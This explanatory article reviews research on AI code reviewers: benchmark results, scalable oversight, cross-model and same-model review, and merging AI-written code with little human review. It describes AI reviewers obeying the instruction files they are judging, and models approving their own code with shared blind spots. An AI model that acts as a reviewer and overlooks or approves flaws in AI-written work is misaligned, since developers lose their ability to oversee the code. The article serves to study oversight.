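Yang and colleagues argue that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to concerns that need human judgment, and that the dividing line runs between claims a tool can verify and judgments about whether an instruction should exist. If so, the tools should have done well on the first kind and badly on the second. They did badly on nearly everything:

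| Category | Human concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fabrication | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staleness | 69 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Completeness | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Triviality | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overreach | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The three tools found almost none of the formatting problems that people had reported, even though AI models can detect typos and broken layout, and AI reviewers on GitHub made hundreds of comments about them. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect a problem.

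The tools also missed all 38 fabrications, although a single search is enough to check some of them, such as the `services/` directory. OpenCode and Claude Code did slightly better on overreach, at 5 percent, than overall. Triviality fits the claim best, because the tools scored one hit between them, compared with about 12 expected at their average rates.

Default instructions probably account for some of the misses. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) recommends a review prompt with the instruction to "avoid nit-level comments" unless the problem makes the change hard to understand. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex posts only issues in its two highest priority classes on GitHub, and a team that wants it to report typos in documentation has to add a rule. Yang and colleagues attribute Codex's last place to low effort because 32 percent of its reviews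 were under 600 characters, but a tool designed to mention only serious problems would also write many short reviews.

OpenAI chose this behaviour deliberately. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that a finding is worth reporting only if its expected benefit outweighs the time a person needs to check it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. The expected benefit is the chance that the finding is correct multiplied by the loss it would prevent, and the expected harm is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the damage a false alarm does. A likely crash scores well, but "Do we need this rule?" scores badly because the reviewer can't be sure of the answer and the loss prevented is hard to estimate.

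The other two tools had similar priorities. In December 2025, OpenCode's *prompts* made bugs the primary focus but also included a check for whether code fitted the project's existing patterns. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a newer hosted service, the service looks by default for bugs that would break a running product. Yang and colleagues used Claude Code's `/review` command, which was once a separate tool that read a pull request in a single pass. Anthropic has since replaced it.

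Default instructions can't fully explain the missed concerns, however. Yang and colleagues report that OpenCode and Claude Code wrote substantive reviews that discussed the instruction files but still found fewer than 4 percent of the concerns human reviewers raised. So people shouldn't rely on these tools with their default instructions to review instruction files. It remains unclear whether the models could do the job with other instructions, and all three models are older than the best available in December 2026.

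### What a fairer test would add

The simplest change would be to ask for the missing kind of review, with a prompt that names the instruction file and has the model consider whether each rule is true, current and necessary. Explicit guidance can make a large difference. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026), Codex found 98 percent of violations of a project's special rules when it had those rules in writing, compared with 58.3 percent in the baseline. But each rule described what to look for, and checking code against such a rule is much easier than judging whether the rule is good.

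The tools should also see the project's history up to the day of the pull request. People who object that a rule is out of date often remember the change that made it so. For example, a reviewer for Decidim, a civic participation platform, wrote that a problem "shouldn't happen anymore" because the project had adopted another tool. Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin already searches the git history and the comments on earlier pull requests. History alone may not be enough. Past design decisions helped an agent find more concerns in the Linux kernel only when it also had a procedure for using them.

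Tools can also make mistakes when they review an old pull request using newer facts. Codex and Claude Code both described Java 25 as the latest version with long-term support in their reviews of an Azure pull request. This was correct when the tools ran, because Oracle had released Java 25 with long-term support in September 2025, but Java 21 was the latest such version at the time of the pull request. Yang and colleagues count the claim as an invented fact. The problem would rarely arise in daily use, where the tools review new pull requests.

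Another problem is that coding agents load instruction files as their own instructions. In several cases, the AI reviewer followed the rules it was supposed to be judging. An agent that has been instructed that "Payment code must never raise an error" is in a poor position to judge whether that rule is sensible. Researchers could avoid this by starting the agent without the project's instruction files and giving it the proposed text as ordinary material to review.

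Finally, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the test gave no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers hadn't raised. This matters most for completeness, which accounts for a third of the human concerns. Many things could be added to an instruction file, so two careful reviewers may ask for different additions and both be right. Researchers could have people check the AI reviewers' other comments as they checked the human ones. As with c-CRAB, a second person's independent review would also show how much of the gap comes from the scoring method.

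## What this means for overseeing AI-written code

Coding agents can now produce more code than people have time to read, so many teams rely on AI reviewers to show them which parts need attention. This works better for bugs than for design concerns. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found that most developers at one large software company now concentrate more on design and intent when they review. That shift could make up for AI reviewers' weakness on design, but only if people still know the code well enough to judge its structure, and the same survey suggests that knowing it that well is getting harder. Meta already lets some authors merge AI-written code without a colleague's prior approval.

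### Relying on an AI reviewer's comments

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work too large or difficult to check unaided, often with help from other AI systems. AI code review is an everyday example. Suppose a coding agent writes a 900-line change for the online shop. An AI reviewer reads all of it and posts five comments, and a programmer reads the comments and the surrounding code before approving the change. If none of the comments mentions that a pricing rule is in `emails.py`, the programmer probably won't notice it either.

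OpenAI built an early version of this arrangement in 2024. CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code to help people judge it. For the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had just found it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases when ChatGPT had made the errors itself. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and made fewer false reports.

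OpenAI acknowledged that the answers were short and that the work focused on errors that a critic can point to in one place. Such errors include the missing check in the discount function, but not the choice to put that function in the wrong file. When researchers insert a bug, they also know what a model should find, so they can reward it for finding the bug. Rewarding a model for judging structure is much harder because two good programmers may disagree about it.

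An AI review can also change how people search for problems. In *Deep Learning-Based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an AI-generated review. According to the summary of the results in Yang and colleagues' CRBugBench paper, the AI reviews redirected the experts' attention, so that they found more minor issues but did not find more of the serious ones. The AI reviews also didn't save the experts time or make them more confident. A current model would probably report more of the serious problems itself, but its review could still draw people away from anything it left out.

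Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 would together catch 82.1 percent of CRBugBench's open-source bugs. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the merge, and the model found 64.2 percent of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. This estimate assumes that people who read the AI's comments first would still find every bug they had found without them, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

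### Missed bugs and missed design comments

Programmers often get another chance to find a bug that slipped through review. If a customer mistypes a coupon code and `check_coupon` crashes, the error log shows the line and someone adds the missing check. But some bugs do serious harm before anyone notices, as the faulty refund function could by costing the shop a lot of money. Missing a design problem in review therefore isn't always worse than missing a bug.

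But putting a function in the wrong file doesn't make any test fail. The shop keeps working, and problems appear only in later changes. A programmer who needs the discount rule for refunds doesn't find it and writes a second version. When the shop raises its cap on discounts, someone updates only one of the two. To catch the resulting bug, a human or AI reviewer would have to know that the other version exists.

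AI reviewers are worse at finding bugs that aren't visible in the diff. In CRBugBench, their odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. Poor structure probably makes more bugs hard to find from the diff alone, because it spreads related code over several places. So if nobody raises a design concern, AI reviewers can miss more bugs in later changes.

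Coding agents may make the problem worse by copying patterns already in the code. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an agent's approach to flawed code as "oh, there's an existing pattern here. Let me do that pattern again". In the survey, 39 percent of respondents said they now more often see code that reimplements existing functionality, and 26 percent said less often, a difference just short of statistical significance. Respondents were evenly split on whether code now breaks architectural or stylistic conventions more often. The survey therefore offers only modest evidence that AI-written code is structured worse. In the 300 open-source projects, the AI suggestions that developers adopted made code only slightly more complex.

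Shallow review may have a similar delayed downside for people. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract and group claims about review from a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads. From these they built a theory with 26 factors and 67 relations between them. In one feedback loop, a heavier workload makes people review less carefully, so they understand less of the code, which makes their next reviews worse. They call the lost understanding "comprehension debt". They present the theory as hypotheses to test, and it is based on what programmers believe about review, which may not match what happens.

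### What developers say has changed

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and received 2,590 survey responses between July 29 and August 21, 2026. All the participants worked at the same company, which gives its developers wide access to AI tools. To keep the survey short, the researchers showed each person only some of the questions, so the following results come from 322 people who had reviewed code before AI tools became common:

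| Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on design, intent and other high-level concerns | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| Review feels less like a chance to mentor the author | 62% | 19% |
| Review is less useful for keeping up my understanding of the codebase | 43% | 38% |

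The last difference is too small to be meaningful. For the question about design discussions, the paper's text gives 56 and 15 percent instead. Those are the figures for the question above it and were probably copied by mistake.

Some interviewees welcomed the shift to high-level concerns because AI tools now deal with many small problems before a person looks at the code. Others had to make the shift because they no longer had time to read every line. This shift could also add to comprehension debt. Agarwal and colleagues propose that people who focus on intent and architecture may understand less of the code, even if they review it carefully, because nobody follows how it works line by line.

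The shift may also be smaller than people think. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers about their comments but didn't count the comments themselves. In the 300 projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, people asked fewer questions about AI-written code than about human-written code, and more often simply requested a change. Those data end in November 2025 and come from open-source projects, so both results may be right. Counting design comments at the surveyed company before and after it adopted AI tools would help show how large the shift is.

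Code authors discuss design less in advance partly because an agent can build a working prototype quickly. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that the team now reviews the design and the code in a single pull request, with the design document as the main object of review. An objection at this stage used to mean redoing work that had taken the author days. If an agent wrote the code in an hour, starting again takes much less time, and reviewers can judge a real program instead of a sketch.

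The reviewer still has to find out why the code is structured as it is. In the survey, 49 percent of respondents said that authors are now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 percent said less often. Sixty percent said they more often receive changes that are too large, while 13 percent said less often. The reviewer may therefore be the first person to think about the design, and may have more code to read and no author who can explain it.

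Newman and colleagues measured contact with AI review in four ways, such as how often people used it, and found that none was associated with less reported difficulty keeping up with pull requests. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (an effect size of 0.16). The most likely explanation is that developers with too much to review turn to AI for help, as some interviewees described, so the result doesn't show that the tools are useless.

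Most respondents thought the tools helped. Seventy-eight percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Perhaps each review takes less time but there are more of them. Reviewers also have to check the AI's comments, and 89 percent said they do. Fifty-four percent said AI comments miss some important issues at least half of the time, and 46 percent worried at least half of the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The survey had no question about which issues the tools missed.

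Respondents who chose the two most helpful changes to their team's process most often picked self-review by the author before submission (27 percent) and more information about the author's intent (26 percent). Nineteen percent picked better documentation of what the team knows about its code but hasn't written down. Information about intent and better documentation would give both people and AI reviewers some of the knowledge that design comments require. These are respondents' opinions, and the researchers didn't test whether the changes improved the code.

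### Could agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that AI agents can serve all four goals of code review at lower cost than people. The paper lists these goals as finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. Monperrus calls having AI write code and people review it a "dead end", arguing that people can't properly check so much plausible code, so they approve it because it looks right and passes its tests. The review queue also grows as agents write faster.

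Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code instead of a person. People would step in when that agent was unsure or when a change exceeded a set level of risk. They would still approve new architectural choices and code that legally requires a responsible person.

Monperrus also responds to the objection that only people can judge whether a change suits a system's long-term design. He argues that ordinary code review never did much to assess design, since reviewers mostly comment on surface defects and style. Design documents and dedicated architecture reviews are better places to do that.

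Some of this is well supported. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47 percent of respondents said it is now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they would like, and 19 percent said it is less common. The best AI reviewer in CRBugBench also found more of the known bugs than human reviewers had found before the merge.

The reply about design is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found design trade-offs in most of the kernel discussions they sampled, so people clearly do discuss design when reviewing individual changes. And if developers discuss design less before submitting code, as the survey suggests, teams are moving away from the separate design reviews that Monperrus relies on.

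Some of the evidence for the quality of AI comments is also old. Monperrus cites CodeReviewer, the early model whose comments Lin and colleagues found often didn't apply to the code. Current tools are much better, but the 2026 studies still found that they missed most of the design concerns people had raised.

In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, a reply published in August, John Allspaw (2026) objects to the argument's method, which is to split review into separate tasks, show that a machine can do each one, and conclude that no human reviewer is needed. Allspaw calls this the "substitution myth" and argues that it leaves out what people do when they combine those tasks and adapt to the situation.

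Allspaw argues that when an experienced engineer reads a change and doesn't understand it, the confusion is itself a finding. It shows that the code is too complex, that its abstraction is wrong or that its purpose is unclear. A language model will process the same code without reporting any confusion. A colleague who has to ask what `check_coupon(order, code, True, False)` does has found that the interface is unclear, even without proposing a better one.

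This point fits Zhong and colleagues' data, in which people often asked questions about human-written code, whereas AI reviewers almost never did. But models may be able to reveal more than the argument implies. Misleading names led several models to describe code wrongly, and a tool could treat such an error as a sign that the code is hard to follow. None of the studies covered here tested whether people also struggle with the passages that models get wrong.

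The signal also depends on people reading the code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 79 percent of those who used AI for review used it to help them understand pull requests. If an AI explains that `check_coupon` applies a discount and saves the order, the reviewer is no longer confused and may never object to the name. The next programmer to call the function won't have seen the explanation. Teams could ask reviewers to note what confuses them before they ask an AI about it.

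Allspaw also argues that people question whether a change is necessary and know things that no repository contains, such as last week's outage or a plan to retire an interface. There is evidence for both points. When reviewing instruction files, people questioned whether a rule should exist far more often than AI reviewers did, and AI tools raised very few of the concerns that people raised. Many developers who rejected CodeRabbit's comments had made a deliberate trade-off that the tool had no way to detect.

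Allspaw also claims, less convincingly, that language models are poor at noticing what is missing. About 18 percent of the CodeRabbit comments in Lin and colleagues' study concerned validation, which includes missing checks. AI reviewers seem to notice when code lacks something that most programs need, but they do worse when the missing thing is specific to the project, as with the content that people wanted added to instruction files.

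Allspaw also argues that people review more carefully because they are responsible for what they approve. That may be true of people who have enough time. But several developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described coworkers who approve changes as a formality, even though they too are responsible for what they approve.

### When one AI checks another

If an AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code, its approval means less. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI reviewer commented on AI-written code. In 872 of them (94 percent), the same agent wrote the code and commented on it, as when Copilot opened a pull request and then reviewed it. These conversations made up only 0.3 percent of the data. An agent's account name also doesn't show which model was running, so Copilot may have used one model to write and another to review.

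*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different model reviews code better than the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the same 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

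| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Using a different model as the reviewer wasn't always better. GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably but made Claude's worse. The relative strength of the models seems to matter more than whether they differ, although an experiment with only two models can't separate these explanations. Xiang and colleagues also noticed that harmful reviews tended to replace a working solution with a new one, while helpful reviews repaired only a small part of the original.

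The damage would probably be smaller in ordinary code review, where the author can ignore a bad comment, than in the experiment, where the reviewer's version automatically became the final answer. The 26 fixes also include one where Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program.

A second experiment found little benefit from mixing models. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol merge three independent reviews of each CRBugBench change into one list. In one version Sol had written all three, and in the other they came from Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These are the shares of bugs found in the five highest-ranked comments:

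| Reviews | Bugs people had found before the merge | Bugs people found later | Average cost per change, before-merge bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50 |
| Three by GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% | $5.14 |
| Three by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $5.57 |

Monperrus recommends several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to protect against missed defects. On CRBugBench, three reviews did slightly better than one, but three different models did no better than the same model three times. However, the benchmark's changes go back to 2015, and people wrote much of that code before coding agents existed. The test therefore can't measure whether a model overlooks faults in its own code that another model would catch.

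Neither experiment measured design comments. Xiang and colleagues scored only whether the final program passed its tests, and competition problems fit in a single file that nobody has to maintain. The case for an independent reviewer of design is plausible but untested. A model that chose the name `validate_refund` because it sounded right may well find it acceptable in review, and another model trained on similar code might too. Researchers could test this by planting the same misleading names in code written by several models and checking which reviewers object. People who know the project, or written rules about its structure, would be more independent of the writer than a second model.

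### Merging without prior human review

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in open-source projects had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the usual level for human-written ones. But for 40 percent of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. Conclusions about how much oversight there is therefore depend on whether such a check counts as review or as authors approving their own work.

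Meta has an official process that uses this kind of check to let authors merge some changes without waiting for a colleague. Maddila and colleagues describe ARCTIC, a system that includes the Spotlight reviewer and two other tools. One uses the developer's conversation with the coding agent to infer what the developer wanted. The other has a model list what the diff does, without seeing the author's description, and compares that list with the developer's intent to produce a "drift" score from 0 to 100. If drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing that needs attention, the author can confirm that the change is correct and merge it.

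Drift covers part of what a human reviewer would ask about a change's purpose. If an agent that was asked to add discount codes also rewrote the shop's login page, the drift score should rise. But drift measures the code against the request, so it can't show that the request was a mistake. It also wouldn't detect the misplaced discount function unless the developer had told the agent where pricing rules belong.

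The signals are useful but far from reliable. On a five-level scale, the drift model matched human judges for 64 percent of 118 diffs, and most of its errors were off by one level. Spotlight's benchmark results showed that it misses many real problems, and it prioritizes correctness, security and performance. A diff with poor structure could therefore easily pass both checks.

By late spring 2026, 78 authors a week were completing the self-review, and 76 percent of the diffs they confirmed went through the faster route. Meta had traced no defects to self-reviewed diffs since the launch. Engineers later reverted (undid) 0.33 percent of these diffs and 0.17 percent of ordinary ones.

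Maddila and colleagues call the higher revert rate acceptable for an early version, and it amounts to fewer than two extra reverts per thousand diffs. They don't give the number of self-reviewed diffs, so the comparison is hard to judge. If there were only 300, their revert rate would reflect a single revert. Teams volunteered, and diffs had to pass the automatic checks first, so one would expect them to be safer than average. A revert rate twice as high is a mild warning sign, though engineers may simply be quicker to undo a change that no colleague has approved.

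Reverts and recorded defects are both weak measures of design quality. Engineers revert a change when it causes trouble soon after the merge, and they are unlikely to record a misplaced function as a defect. A better test would be to have engineers work on code merged by each route a few months later, and compare how long they took and how much they had to restructure.

Anthropic relies on its own models even more. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, reports that Claude writes about 80 percent of the code the company merges, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. He describes Claude as the primary reviewer as well as the primary author. Engineers direct the work, set its goals and are responsible for final approval.

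Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an AI review in which several agents look for bugs at the same time, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. Anthropic runs this review on nearly every pull request but leaves approval to people. The share of its pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. Anthropic doesn't break these comments down by subject, and a process for finding and confirming bugs has no obvious step for raising concerns about the code's structure.

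According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the team that makes Claude Code now uses several layers of automated checks and AI reviews, followed by risk-based human approval. The team aims to spend less time on manual review without causing more regressions (new faults in features that used to work) or failures in the running product. These goals are sensible, but a team could meet both while its code became steadily harder to change.

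Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can handle review alone only for small changes with minor consequences, and they recommend that people keep responsibility for long-term maintainability. Applying this advice depends on what a company counts as risk, because a change that is harmless today can still have lasting consequences for the design. For example, a short helper function can't take the shop offline, but if ten other files come to depend on its confusing parameters, correcting them will be a large job. To catch such cases, a team could send every change that adds or alters a shared interface to someone who knows that part of the code, even if the AI reviewer found no bugs. It could also have people review a random sample of the other merged changes in full, before they see any AI comments, to estimate how many design concerns the AI reviewer misses.
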